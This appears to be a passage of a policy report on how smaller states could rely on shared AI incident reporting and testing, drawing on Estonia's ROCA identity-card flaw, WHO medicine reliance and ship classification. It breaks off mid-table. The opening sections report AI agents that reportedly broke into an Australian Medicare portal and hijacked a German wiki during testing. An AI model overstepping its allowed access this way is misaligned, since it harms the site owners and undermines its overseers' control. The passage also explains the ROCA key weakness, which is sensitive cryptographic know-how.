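Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. In 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats to them and worrying new capabilities. Only the companies are parties to the agreement, so a government that wants the information must get it from one of them.

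The Forum would therefore not have told Ghana anything directly, but it might have helped indirectly, because a developer that learns what a rival's agent did can look for similar behaviour in its own records. At the October hearing, Anthropic reported that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems. It isn't publicly known whether a message through the Forum prompted the review. Companies also have reasons to withhold details, since a frank account of an accident could help a competitor or be used as evidence in court.

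### Whom the law obliges a developer to tell

A legal duty to report, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, has the advantage that developers can't wait until they feel ready. Fortune reports that the deadline for telling the AI Office is 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents, but those limits come from the voluntary Code of Practice. The Act itself says only "without undue delay".

The table applies several deadlines to the Medicare incident, as if each had covered it and the clock had started on 12 August.

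| Rule | Whom the developer must tell | Latest date for a report |
|---|---|---|
| EU, two-day limit | The AI Office | 14 August |
| Illinois, 72-hour limit (not yet in force) | The state's attorney general and emergency agency | 15 August |
| EU, 15-day limit | The AI Office | 27 August |
| No legal deadline, as in Australia | Services Australia, by OpenAI's choice | 10 September |

Even the slowest of these deadlines would have required a report two weeks before Australia got one. But none of these rules makes a developer tell the foreign state whose website its agent entered, so the developer could have reported to Brussels or Illinois without Services Australia knowing.

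The incident may also have been too minor to require reporting. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers harms such as deaths, serious property damage and serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so reading some statistics is unlikely to qualify. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, also focuses on injuries and catastrophic risks. Fortune reported that no American law required OpenAI to disclose incidents of this kind.

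OpenAI did send the European Commission a report about a German wiki that its agents had hijacked, though the Commission wouldn't say when it arrived. The hijacking doesn't seem much more serious than a break-in at a health agency, so if the agent had entered a Latvian ministry's portal, OpenAI might well have reported it to the AI Office. Latvia, unlike Ghana, would also have had a supervisor with the power to demand more. In this case, being in the EU's market might have helped a country more than belonging to Five Eyes.

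California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, mentions the Australian websites. It alleges that the company had made public only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it admitted to investigators, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese news report citing NBC. That would leave at least 53 undisclosed. The attorney general also says that OpenAI notified dozens of organisations, Inc. Russia reports. Some could be in countries with no reporting law, and outsiders cannot tell whether those organisations informed their governments.

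### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, the day after Albanese's announcement in Australian time, the American government announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Axios reported that the two countries had also agreed to regular talks on advanced AI, with the next due by November.

Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company's network during a test, Washington could explain that it was an accident before Beijing treated it as an attack. This works only if the developer tells the American government quickly. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell the victim, and a delay that long between two nuclear powers would be alarming.

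Nothing announced so far gives other countries a place in the channel or a copy of its messages. Ghana could learn through it about an agent in its own systems only if Washington or Beijing chose to tell it, so Ghana would have been no better placed than Australia. The channel also didn't exist in August, when a message could have helped.

### Australia's plans for compulsory notice

Albanese's government has said that AI companies will have to report incidents. The review's third recommendation is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published review creates no duty and sets no start date. Ministers have promised a regulator that could penalise companies for failing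 to notify the government "rapidly". They plan to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027 but haven't decided how quickly companies would have to report.

The government also expects to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties, which is sensible because a developer that expected a fine for every incident it found would have less reason to look. But a reporting deadline normally starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that doesn't look never has to report. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find this incident, and did so only after a much bigger one had prompted a search. A good law would also make developers keep records of what their agents do online and check them regularly. OpenAI has promised more monitoring during training and is now reviewing tests back to November 2025.

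An Australian law would protect only Australia, so Ghana would need its own. A developer would have less reason to resist a reporting duty than a demand for testing, because telling a government something the company already knows takes little work. But a small state would find it hard to punish a company that has no staff or property there.

Ghana could, without passing a law, give every large developer the address of its national incident team and make sure that someone reads the messages at night and at weekends. OpenAI has promised a taskforce with independent Australian members to improve how it notifies the Australian government, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*. The early-warning systems in the Paris Declaration could start with a list of such addresses for every country, so that a developer would know whom to contact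 in Ghana without setting up a separate taskforce.

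## Estonia's identity cards and internationally recognised security certificates

Estonia also received a late warning in 2017, about a flaw that could have let attackers work out the secret keys in roughly 750,000 of its identity cards. Unlike the Medicare portal, the cards had a security certificate, issued by a government agency under the Common Criteria, the most widely recognised system for certifying the security of computer products.

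### From laboratory to certificate

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of products such as chips, firewalls and operating systems. A company that wants to sell a firewall to governments first writes down what the product does to stay secure and which parts of it the test will cover. It then hires a licensed laboratory, which sets up the firewall following the company's instructions and checks each claim. A national certifying body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Under mutual recognition, the other members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept the certificate as if they had issued it themselves.

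Patel, who used to carry out such evaluations at an American laboratory, writes in *SoK* (2026) that an evaluation costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes months to years. With mutual recognition, the company pays for one evaluation instead of one per country and, as the testing firm atsec (2012) points out, can spread the cost over a larger market. The company chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory the same reason to be lenient that an AI developer's private auditor has.

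### Who issues certificates and who accepts them

The arrangement has 36 members, according to its official website, the Common Criteria Portal. Half of them issue certificates and half only accept them.

| Role | Members |
|---|---|
| Issue and accept certificates | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Malaysia, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Turkey, the United States |
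| Only accept certificates | Austria, Bangladesh, Belgium, Britain, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Ethiopia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Indonesia, Israel, Jordan, New Zealand, Pakistan, Slovakia, Ukraine |

Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events* reports that Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 because it thought evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to security, and because demand from British buyers and developers was low. New Zealand, which had issued certificates through a body shared with Australia, gave up its part in 2021. Singapore left the arrangement in 2015 because it lacked the resources to run its programme properly. It returned a year later as a member that only accepted certificates, and began issuing them in 2019. Poland and Qatar have also moved from accepting to issuing.

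Britain and New Zealand lost little when they stopped issuing certificates, since they can still use those issued by other members. But if most of the other issuing members also stopped, the arrangement would depend on a few certifying bodies.

Estonia is on neither list, and it wasn't a member in 2017. It relied on a certified product without a seat on the committees that run the arrangement.

### Why the members narrowed recognition in 2014

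Common Criteria certificates have seven levels. Higher levels involve closer scrutiny and cost more. Governments in the Common Criteria arrangement used to recognise one another's certificates up to level 4. In September 2014 the 26 members at the time lowered the limit to level 2, except for products that a laboratory has tested against a jointly agreed profile, whose certificates they still recognise up to level 4. Governments, sellers and laboratories write each profile together, setting the security requirements and tests for one type of product, such as firewalls. The change took full effect in September 2017, after a three-year transition.

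Officially, the members wanted to raise the security of ordinary products without making them more expensive or slower to reach the market, and to make test results comparable and reproducible. atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) concludes more bluntly that some countries no longer trusted other countries' certificates at the levels they had once accepted. The firm sells evaluations and disliked the new direction, but its explanation fits the official aim of comparable results, which would hardly have needed a reform if results were already comparable.

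Closer scrutiny depends more on the evaluator's skill, so two laboratories could award the same level after doing quite different work. A joint profile reduces this problem by specifying the tests in advance.

### A shortcut in the mathematics

Estonians use their identity cards to log in to public services and sign documents online. The chip in each card holds a private key, and anyone can check a signature with the matching public key. The cards used a method called RSA, in which the chip picks two very large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes only their product, N. Anyone who could work out p and q from N could impersonate the cardholder. If the primes are chosen at random and are long enough, no known computer can find them from N in a useful time.

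Finding large primes at random is slow on a small chip. Infineon, the German company that made the chips, supplied a software library that constructed the primes with a formula instead, most likely to save time:

p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

*M* is a fixed number that anyone can calculate. It is the product of the first few dozen primes or more, depending on the length of the key. "Mod *M*" means the remainder after dividing by *M*. Only the values of *k* and *a* change from one prime to the next.

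In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, Nemec, Sys and colleagues calculate the effect on a short key of 512 bits. Each of its primes has 256 bits, so the chip should choose from about 2²⁵⁶ numbers. Because k has only 37 bits and a has 62, it instead chooses from 2⁹⁹. That is still too many to try one by one, but the formula reveals enough about each prime for an attacker to calculate the rest with a known technique.

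For a 1,024-bit key, the attack takes at most three months on a single processor core. For a 2,048-bit key, the most common length in 2017, it takes at most 100 years, and half that on average. The work can easily be split among cores, so an attacker who rented a thousand of them could break the longer key in at most about five weeks. The researchers called the flaw ROCA, short for Return of Coppersmith's Attack, and estimated that it affected at least tens of millions of devices worldwide.

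### What the laboratories didn't test

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, had certified the chip platform in the Estonian cards. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) gives its certificate number as ANSSI-CC-2013/55. Germany's agency, the BSI, had certified other Infineon chips that used the same library. Some of the affected devices had certificates above level 5, which require much closer scrutiny than the certificates the members now recognise automatically.

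The library had contained the flawed formula since at least 2012. Laboratories keep their detailed test records confidential, so outsiders can't say exactly what the evaluators tried. But Nemec and colleagues report that Infineon's library was available only as compiled code, even for certification, so evaluators could not have read the formula in the source code.

The way evaluations work probably contributed too. Evaluators mostly follow set steps to check a list of claims, and as Patel points out, there can be no set steps for finding a flaw that nobody has thought of. If the claim was that the chip could generate a working 2,048-bit key, the chip would have passed, because its keys did work.

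The researchers didn't have the source code either. They generated a large number of keys on Infineon's cards, divided the primes by small numbers and noticed that the remainders were unevenly spread. A laboratory could have done the same with a few cards and an ordinary computer, but apparently none did.

A certificate covers only what the laboratory tested, which may be less than buyers realise. Janovsky and colleagues give the example of a certified network camera whose evaluators assumed that no attacker could connect a device to its local network. The evaluators therefore probably never tested the network connection, where many buyers would expect an attack.

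### Ten weeks between two warnings

The researchers first told Infineon privately, so that it could warn its large customers before the flaw became public. Infineon very probably knew by early June 2017, because an Austrian provider of electronic signatures was already dealing with the flaw then. Janovsky and colleagues don't say when the French and German certifying bodies found out.

On 20 June Austria sent the other members of the European Union a memo that named two affected card products and described a weakness in a library that generated RSA keys. *Vulnerability discovered in spring kept quiet*, an article in the Estonian newspaper Postimees, reports that Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) read the memo and decided that it didn't concern the Estonian card. A representative of Gemalto, which made the cards, later claimed that he had also told Estonia about the flaw in June.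 Estonian agencies replied that his information had been very vague. The agencies understood the danger only in the last days of August, weeks before local elections with online voting, when the Czech researchers contacted them directly.

A later test by Janovsky and colleagues helps explain RIA's mistake. They started with the two products in the Austrian memo and followed references in the certificates to find other products that shared a component. This led to two Infineon chips and then to more than a hundred other certificates, but Estonia's wasn't among them because its cards used a different Infineon chip. An expert could have found the link by searching for every chip with the same version of the library. But the memo named the company that had assembled the cards' platform, not Infineon, so RIA had little reason to start that search.

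### How Estonia replaced the keys

Estonia couldn't repair Infineon's library, so its engineers stopped using it to make RSA keys and moved the cards to elliptic-curve cryptography, a different method that the same chips could run. Cybernetica, an Estonian company that worked on the repair, says the idea came quickly, mainly because there was hardly any alternative. Most of the time went on writing and testing new software for the cards, adapting the system that updated them remotely, and preparing other online services to accept the new keys.

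That autumn the police suspended the electronic functions of 760,000 cards, according to ITPro's *Ex-Estonian president*. The prime minister, Jüri Ratas, said he knew of no identity theft but that the threat had become real. Documents already signed stayed valid because each signature carried a time stamp that could show it predated the news of the flaw.

Estonia recovered without issuing hundreds of thousands of new cards because its engineers understood the system and could change it. A state that had only the certificate could have switched off the cards, but would have had to wait for Gemalto or Infineon to repair them. That wait might have been long for Estonia, which was one small customer among many. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) calls the country's 800,000 flawed cards a negligible share of those affected worldwide.

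Estonia was also lucky. Its own experts had misread the June memo, and if the chips had supported only RSA, no software update would have been enough. *Lessons Learned from the Estonian National ID Security Flaw* (Schneier, 2017) quotes recommendations drawn up afterwards, which were to depend less on a single digital identity system, expand the capacity for updating and replacing cards, and include fast emergency help in governments' contracts with suppliers.

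### How often certified products turn out to have flaws

Janovsky and colleagues work at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, as did most of the team that found ROCA. They matched Common Criteria certificates against the American government's database of known vulnerabilities.

| Certificates | Number examined | With at least one known vulnerability | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 1,631 | 88 | 5.4% |
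| Archived | 3,725 | 274 | 7.4% |

The true shares are probably higher, because the software could match only 684 of the certificates to product names in the database, and the smart-card industry seldom reports flaws there. But about one in ten of the matches the researchers checked by hand was wrong.

About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product had received its certificate, so the laboratory couldn't have looked them up. The other 41% were already public, though some of those products may have included a fix.

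Products certified at higher levels had about as many known vulnerabilities as the rest, but those vulnerabilities tended to be less serious. The correlation between level and severity was −0.28, where 0 means no link and −1 means a perfect inverse link. Closer scrutiny may well have helped, though careful companies may also be more likely to pay for it. The analysis left out smart cards, so it can't show whether a higher level would have helped Estonia.

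The team also read 25 official updates to certified products with known vulnerabilities. In one case, the seller left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual to make sure users kept it switched off. In another, the seller took three years to fix three vulnerabilities that were already public when the product was certified.

*Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) examined how far one fault can spread. It found that about 62% of certified smart-card products reuse parts of other certified products. An Infineon chip with the ROCA flaw had the most products depending on it, directly or indirectly, with 77.

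### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

As with Infineon's library, a few organisations test frontier models and a great many people depend on the result. A hospital's chatbot and a tax office's search tool may run on the same model, so a fault in it would affect both, just as one formula weakened the keys in many different cards. A warning that named only the chatbot would mean as little to the tax office as the Austrian memo meant to RIA. A government could guard against this with little effort by listing the model and version each of its applications uses, and by asking its partners to name the model in any warning they send.

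The comparison with AI is weaker on how long a test result stays valid. Infineon's chip design stayed the same for years, and members keep a certificate on their active list for five years. Even so, Patel writes that when a seller issues a security patch, the customer must either install it and leave the certified version behind or keep the certified version with a known security flaw. Customers would face this choice constantly with an AI model whose developer changes the safeguards every few weeks, and the developer would often make it for them.

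Evaluators also need exact claims to check. They can confirm that a chip uses a particular key length, but Patel notes that nobody has worked out an equivalent list of requirements for a system that learns its behaviour from data. Judging by the 2014 reform, mutual recognition of AI tests would have to wait for such a list.

Estonia could also check the warning for itself. A computer can check within microseconds, without Infineon's help, whether Infineon's library generated a given public key. No such quick check exists for a dangerous ability in an AI model. The Czech researchers didn't need anyone's permission either, because they could study cards already in use. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model in much the same way, but not a closed model that its developer hasn't released.

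A closed AI model is easier to repair in one respect, because its developer can change it for every customer within a day, while Estonia had to update its cards one at a time. But Estonian engineers wrote their own fix and knew what it did, whereas a ministry using a closed model has to trust the developer's account of the repair. The ministry can at least follow the Estonian advice about alternatives by setting up its most important services so that they can switch to another company's model.

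## Medicines regulators that rely on other regulators' assessments

A medicines regulator that relies on a foreign assessment can often read all of it, including the inspectors' reports on the factory, whereas Estonia had a certificate for its identity cards but not the laboratory's test records. Through the World Health Organization (WHO), 69 national regulators and the Caribbean Community use such reports to decide which products to allow. By the end of 2025 they had granted 1,712 approvals this way for medicines, vaccines, diagnostic tests and mosquito-control products, according to WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026).

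Most of these regulators are in poor or middle-income countries, and researchers have measured how fast they approve medicines and how good those medicines are. Probably no other field has as full a record of poorer states relying on shared safety assessments. These states have good reason to rely on them, since WHO (2026) estimates that 70% of countries have systems too weak to oversee medicines and vaccines effectively.

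### How WHO assesses a product

WHO started assessing vaccines in 1987 so that UNICEF, the UN children's fund, would know which ones were fit to buy. It added medicines in 2001, when Indian companies were making cheap generic HIV drugs. *Should Digital Interventions for HIV Self-Testing Be Regulated* explains that many buyers didn't trust India's regulators to oversee those companies. WHO calls its approval prequalification.

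A manufacturer sends WHO a file describing what the product contains, how the factory makes it and the evidence that it works. WHO's assessors study the file, and its inspectors check the factory. Many of the assessors work for national regulators, including those of Botswana, Ethiopia and Zambia, and bring what they learn back to those agencies.

WHO also relies on other regulators. In 2025 it carried out 50 of its 186 inspections as desk reviews of what trusted regulators had already found. If a strong regulator has approved a product, WHO shortens its own assessment. GHTC's *New report credits WHO with reforms that accelerate access to health innovations* describes a review of two dozen products in which the shorter process cut the average time from 17 months to six.

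Manufacturers have paid WHO $144 million in prequalification fees since 2017, or about $16 million a year, which is close to the working budget of CAISI, the American AI testing centre. The fee goes to WHO whatever it decides, so a manufacturer can't choose a more lenient assessor as an AI developer can. But some manufacturers pay late or not at all, and WHO also needs money from governments and foundations. The department lost 35 experienced staff in 2025 because of cuts in foreign aid. It prequalified 32 finished medicines that year, down from 48 the year before, so every country that uses the list had fewer new products to choose from.

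WHO's list of prequalified medicines seems to identify better ones. *Combating poor-quality anti-malarial medicines* cites a 2008 survey in which 3 of 83 prequalified medicines (3.6%) failed quality tests, compared with 29 of 48 others (60.4%). Careful manufacturers are probably more likely to apply, so WHO's checks may not explain the whole difference. This hardly matters to a buyer, because the list identifies the better medicines either way.

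### The full report, in confidence

A prequalified medicine still needs approval in each country where it goes on sale. WHO's Collaborative Registration Procedure, which began in 2013 after a pilot with Zimbabwe and nine other countries, lets national regulators use WHO's work instead of repeating it. In Zambia, for example, it would go like this:

1. The manufacturer applies to the Zambian regulator with the same file it gave WHO, apart from small differences such as the label, and lets WHO share its reports.
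2. The regulator agrees to use the procedure for this product.
3. WHO gives named Zambian officials access to its assessment and inspection reports on a secure website.
4. The officials check that the product is the same one WHO assessed, and consider anything particular to Zambia.
5. The regulator decides within 90 days of getting access to the reports. It then has another 30 days to tell WHO and the manufacturer, according to *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry*.

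A related procedure covers products that a trusted regulator has approved. That regulator shares its unredacted reports and confirms a summary of the product's quality (Roldão Santos, WHO, 2025, *Facilitated Regulatory Pathways through Reliance*). The relying country uses the summary to check that it is getting the same product. The target is 90 working days, about four months. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the British, Swiss and Australian regulators were among those sharing reports in November 2025, but the US regulator was not.

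The manufacturer decides whether WHO may share the reports (WHO, 2018), so companies have some of the same control over evidence that AI developers have. But a manufacturer that refuses must go through the ordinary national review, which is usually slower, and can't sell the medicine until that review ends.

The Zambian regulator can still say no. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) advises regulators to use other authorities' work wherever possible and to concentrate on work that nobody abroad can do for them, such as watching for side effects, checking products already on sale, and overseeing local factories and distributors. Some governments still fear that relying on others will weaken their authority, according to APACMed (2026), a medical technology industry body.

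### Rating the regulators

A regulator in Lusaka can't easily check the quality of its Jakarta counterpart's work, so WHO assesses regulators for all of them. It uses a benchmarking tool that covers functions such as inspection, laboratory testing and safety monitoring, and gives each regulator a maturity level. Level 3 means a stable, well-functioning system. In 2025, Ethiopia became the ninth African country to reach it.

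Since 2022 WHO has also kept a list of regulators that others can rely on, each of which must pass an evaluation of how it performs in practice. By the end of 2025 the list had 41 authorities in 38 countries. Indonesia joined that year, along with Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan. WHO is replacing its older category of "stringent" regulators with this list, which gives regulators in middle-income countries a way to qualify.

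### How much time reliance saves

WHO's preferred example of reliance is lenacapavir, a drug that prevents HIV infection. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assessed it in the first three quarters of 2025. Zambia then approved it in 12 working days and Zimbabwe in 18. South Africa reviewed the drug under its own procedure from March to the end of October. Zambia approved it on 4 November, days after South Africa. Reliance therefore saved Zambia's regulator months of work, but the regulator still had to wait for EMA to finish.

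Most approvals take longer. On the route for products that a trusted regulator has approved, the median in 2025 was 111 working days, or about five months, including the time companies took to answer questions. WHO reports the share of products that countries registered within the target time:

| Who made the original assessment | WHO's goal | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | 60% | 58% | 69% | 53% |
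| A trusted regulator | 40% | 35% | 46% | 67% |

Regulators do not have to meet the deadline, and nearly half of the 2025 registrations through WHO's own route missed it. Very few vaccines have gone through that route, with one registration in 2025 against WHO's target of 35.

*Availability of medical abortion medicines in eight countries* found that approval could take 90 days with reliance or another fast track, and up to five years without either. The difference between these figures exaggerates the time usually saved, because it compares a good case with the worst one. The study also found that all eight countries underused WHO's procedure.

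Better management alone might save some of the time that reliance appears to save. According to *Regulatory registration timelines of generic medicines in South Africa*, the South African regulator's median time to finish a review was 1,470 days under its old process and 501 days under the next one. In a pilot that adjusted the review to the product's risk, it was 68 days. A slow regulator might therefore save a lot of time by reorganising its own work, whether or not it also reads foreign reports.

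*The World Health Organization Prequalification Program and Clinical Pharmacology in 2030* records 403 approvals by 2018, and the number has grown quickly since. But APACMed warns that reliance programmes sometimes measure success by "vanity metrics", such as how many agreements they have signed. It would rather they measured the time saved for patients and the staff time freed for other work.

### Joint reviews in southern Africa

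In 2013, the medicines regulators of Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia set up ZaZiBoNa, through which they write assessments together rather than rely on another regulator's. They had large backlogs and struggled to keep trained staff, according to *Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa Collaborative*.

A company must apply to at least two member countries and pay each one's fee. One assessor leads the review with support from another, and assessors from all the active members then discuss their report. The group can only make a recommendation, because no regional law lets it approve a medicine. All 16 countries in the Southern African Development Community now belong to the group, but *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa* counts only nine active members, the ones able to assess medicines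 and inspect factories themselves.

ZaZiBoNa had assessed 333 applications by December 2021, with a median of 12 months to a recommendation, according to *Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa Collaborative*. Four years later it had recommended a total of 211 products, so many applications must have failed or been withdrawn. ZaZiBoNa is slower than WHO's procedure, but its members gain practice in assessing medicines, which they would need if WHO stopped providing reports.

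The African Medicines Agency is meant to coordinate such work across the continent. It became operational in October 2025 and inaugurated seven technical committees a year later, according to African Medicines Agency (2026). National authorities still decide which medicines may be sold. A continent-wide pilot of joint assessment has produced recommendations for 12 products.

African governments have been slow to pay for the agency. In August 2025 the head of Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, asked why countries still weren't contributing "the modest $100,000 per country" to get it running (Africa CDC, *Remarks At the Opening Session of the 75th Session*, 2025). Africa CDC had paid the acting director's salary for eight months. At that rate, the 27 countries that had ratified the treaty by March 2024 would contribute $2.7 million in total. The European Commission and Belgium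 had promised €14 million towards the preparations (Monitor, *African Medicines Agency gets Shs57b shot in the arm*), so the African-run agency at first depended largely on foreign money.

### Flawed studies behind hundreds of medicines

A company that copies a medicine must show that the body absorbs the copy in the same way as the original. Volunteers take both versions, and a laboratory measures how much of the drug reaches their blood. Under the usual rule, the copy passes if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of its result to the original's lies entirely between 80% and 125%. A copy that delivers 84% as much as the original, with an interval from 77% to 92%, would fail because the interval extends below 80%.

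Many companies hire a contract research organisation to run these studies. One, Synapse Labs in Pune, India, had tested more than 400 products for companies in the European Union. In 2023 inspectors found irregularities in its data and inadequate documentation and computer systems. Spain's regulator asked for a Europe-wide review, and in December EMA's experts recommended suspending almost 400 medicines, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *EMA committee recommends suspension of almost 400 medicines owing to flawed studies*. EMA confirmed the recommendation in March 2024, after some of the companies had asked it to reconsider, according to its *Synapse* (2024).

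Some of these medicines had reached the market through mutual recognition, so one country's acceptance of an unreliable study had carried over to others. Regulators had approved the medicines without first comparing Synapse's reports with its original records. An assessor who only reads a report can't tell whether the blood samples actually gave the results it lists. If a regulator had inspected the company earlier, it evidently hadn't found enough to stop others from accepting the studies.

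EMA spoke of irregularities rather than fraud, but the case wasn't isolated. EMA also recommended suspending medicines tested by Synchron Research Services in Ahmedabad, and Citeline's *Semler Dirty Data* reports that nearly 300 products had relied on flawed studies by Semler Research in Bengaluru. WHO also inspects sites that run this kind of study, but it visited only six in 2025.

Once the regulators knew, they could at least act, because they had a list of every medicine that depended on Synapse. They could keep those for which companies had other good evidence.

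### Contaminated syrups in The Gambia

On 21 June 2022 an Indian company, Maiden Pharmaceuticals, imported a consignment of children's syrups into The Gambia and distributed them to pharmacies. From 24 June a kidney specialist at the country's only teaching hospital saw an unusual number of children with failing kidneys, according to *Causes and risk factors for an acute kidney injury outbreak among children*. Dozens of children died. In *Acute Kidney Injury Among Children Likely Associated with Diethylene Glycol–Contaminated Medications*, Bastani, Jammeh and colleagues (2023) identified medicines contaminated with diethylene glycol as the likely cause.

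Diethylene glycol is a poison found in antifreeze and brake fluid. Manufacturers sometimes use it in place of a safe but more expensive ingredient. *Protective factors against acute kidney injury in children* reports at least 15 major poisoning outbreaks since 1937, so the danger was well known.

The Gambia had no laboratory of its own to test medicines, and no one chemically tested the syrup before pharmacies sold it. Even a perfect file would not have replaced that test, because a file describes how a manufacturer says it makes a product, and a poisoned batch doesn't match the description. Someone could have tested a sample before the shipment left India or after it arrived. The test can be simple. In 2025 WHO began training regulators to look for the poison with thin-layer chromatography, which separates a drop of the sample into its ingredients on a coated plate.

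The wider warning also came late. WHO issued an alert about four of Maiden's syrups on 5 October (Chopra, Attia and colleagues, 2023, *Cough syrups*), 103 days after the specialist began to see the cases.

WHO runs a global database of suspected side effects that should help catch such harms, and 182 countries take part in the programme behind it. But of the 3.2 million reports it received in 2025, about 82,000 (under 3%) came from WHO's African region. A harm that mainly affects Africans could therefore go unnoticed for longer than one that affects Europeans.

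### What AI testing lacks by comparison

A health ministry that relies on a foreign AI test has much less to work with than a medicines regulator.

| What a relying medicines regulator has | The nearest equivalent for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| An agreed pass mark for many tests | Scores, but rarely an agreed line between pass and fail |
| The full assessment and inspection reports, in confidence | Usually a summary or a redacted report |
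| A law that keeps a product off the market until the regulator approves it | In most countries, none; the EU can restrict a model but doesn't approve each one in advance |
| A trusted body that rates the regulators | None; the Network compares test methods, not its members' competence |

The legal requirement for approval before sale probably matters most, because it helps a regulator get the other things it needs. Manufacturers let WHO share their files because they want to sell in Zambia and can't do so without approval. An AI developer loses nothing by refusing to show Ghana a test report if Ghanaians can buy the model anyway.

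Even with the full file, every government could be reading the same wrong figures, as with Synapse, unless one of them or an auditor they trusted examined the original transcripts. To avoid The Gambia's mistake, each government would also have to test the version its hospitals received.

### Could AI have the same system?

Those who think smaller states can rely on third-party auditors and shared safety testing of AI can point out that WHO built its system in stages, starting with vaccines in 1987 and adding a formal list of regulators 35 years later. Prequalification began as a condition of purchase for UN agencies that buy on behalf of many countries, not as a law. Health ministries could start the same way by making testing a condition of buying AI models.

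Some of the other parts need no new science either. The British institute or the EU's AI Office could share its full reports with named officials in other countries through a secure website, if developers agreed and the law allowed it. An independent body could rate AI institutes on their staff, procedures and freedom to publish, none of which changes when a new model comes out.

A country can also rely on the original regulator again when a manufacturer changes a product approved through the trusted-regulator route, and it aims to decide within 30 working days. Regulators of medical devices, which change faster than most medicines, are trying reliance too. IMDRF (2026), their international forum, recommends it to cope with scarce resources in a field with "rapid development and adoption timelines".

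The objection is that AI changes even faster. A regulator that received a full report on Anthropic's Mythos Preview in early April 2026 and took the whole 90 working days would have decided in mid-August. Mythos 5 was already out by then, and Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September. Even thirty working days is six weeks, and a developer may change a model's safeguards several times in that period. WHO says that regulatory frameworks "often struggle to keep pace" with AI.

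A regulator as quick as Zambia's was with lenacapavir would have finished reviewing Mythos Preview before the end of April. Reliance could therefore be fast enough, provided that the original tester also works fast and the ministry has staff ready to read the report. WHO struggles to respond quickly even for medicines. In 2025, when manufacturers reported changes to prequalified vaccines, it gave a first response within its 90-day target only 27% of the time.

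Medicines regulators' pass marks seem harder to copy for AI than their procedures. The rule for generics works because scientists can measure the drug in a volunteer's blood and know roughly how much variation patients can tolerate. Nobody has shown how many hacking puzzles an AI model must solve before it becomes dangerous to a hospital. Until someone does, governments could share full reports and rate one another's institutes, but each would have to decide for itself what result is good enough.

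It is also harder with AI to check that the product in use is the one that was tested. A pharmacist in Lusaka can compare a box of pills with the approved description, and a laboratory can analyse the pills. With an open-weight model, a ministry can compare a digital fingerprint of its copy with that of the tested version. A closed model runs on the developer's computers and may change without a new name, so the ministry would need a contract requiring the developer to announce every change. The ministry could also put the same short set of questions to the model each week, in the country's own languages, and ask the developer to explain any sudden change in the answers.

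## Ship inspection by private societies on behalf of flag states

A shipowner can choose who inspects its ship, unlike a medicine manufacturer, which can't choose the WHO assessors who read its file. Most ship inspectors work for private companies called classification societies, which the shipowner pays. Governments then treat the inspection results as their own.

Every merchant ship sails under the flag of the state that registers it. This flag state has to make sure the ship meets international safety rules, but it may have few inspectors, and the ship may never visit the country. It can therefore authorise a private classification society to do the checks. According to *Classification Societies in a Nutshell* (IACS, 2022), a society classes ships by checking them against its own technical rules. When it acts for a flag state, it also checks them against the law and issues the legal certificates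 in the state's name. More than 50 organisations offer some form of classification, but IACS, the association of the main societies, estimates that its members class over 90% of the commercial tonnage in international trade (IACS, 2022).

Some flag states delegate nearly everything to the societies, while Germany delegates only narrow tasks, according to Deutsche Flagge's *Classification societies*. Several of the largest registers belong to small states. Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 16,474 inspections in European and Canadian ports in 2025. Ships registered in Liberia, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Malta and the Bahamas accounted for 7,506 of them, or 46%. The Marshall Islands has about 40,000 people, and its ships had 1,657 inspections, eight times as many as Britain's.

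The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), one of the biggest societies, does a "special survey" every five years and lighter surveys in between (Judge Livingston, 2012, in *Reino de España v. American Bureau of Shipping*). In a special survey, inspectors go inside the tanks and measure the thickness of the steel with ultrasound. If they find too much corrosion, they tell the owner what to repair before ABS renews the certificates.

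### The Erika

On 11 December 1999 the tanker Erika was carrying 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil from Dunkirk to Italy when its hull began to fail in the Bay of Biscay. It broke in two the next day, and the oil polluted several hundred kilometres of French coast. The ship was 24 years old and flew Malta's flag, and the Italian society RINA had issued its certificates.

The *Report of the Enquiry into the Sinking of the Erika*, by France's commission of enquiry into accidents at sea (CPEM), traces the ship's earlier inspections. The Erika's weakest part was a pair of ballast tanks, which hold sea water to keep a ship stable.

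| Date | Inspector | What it found | What followed |
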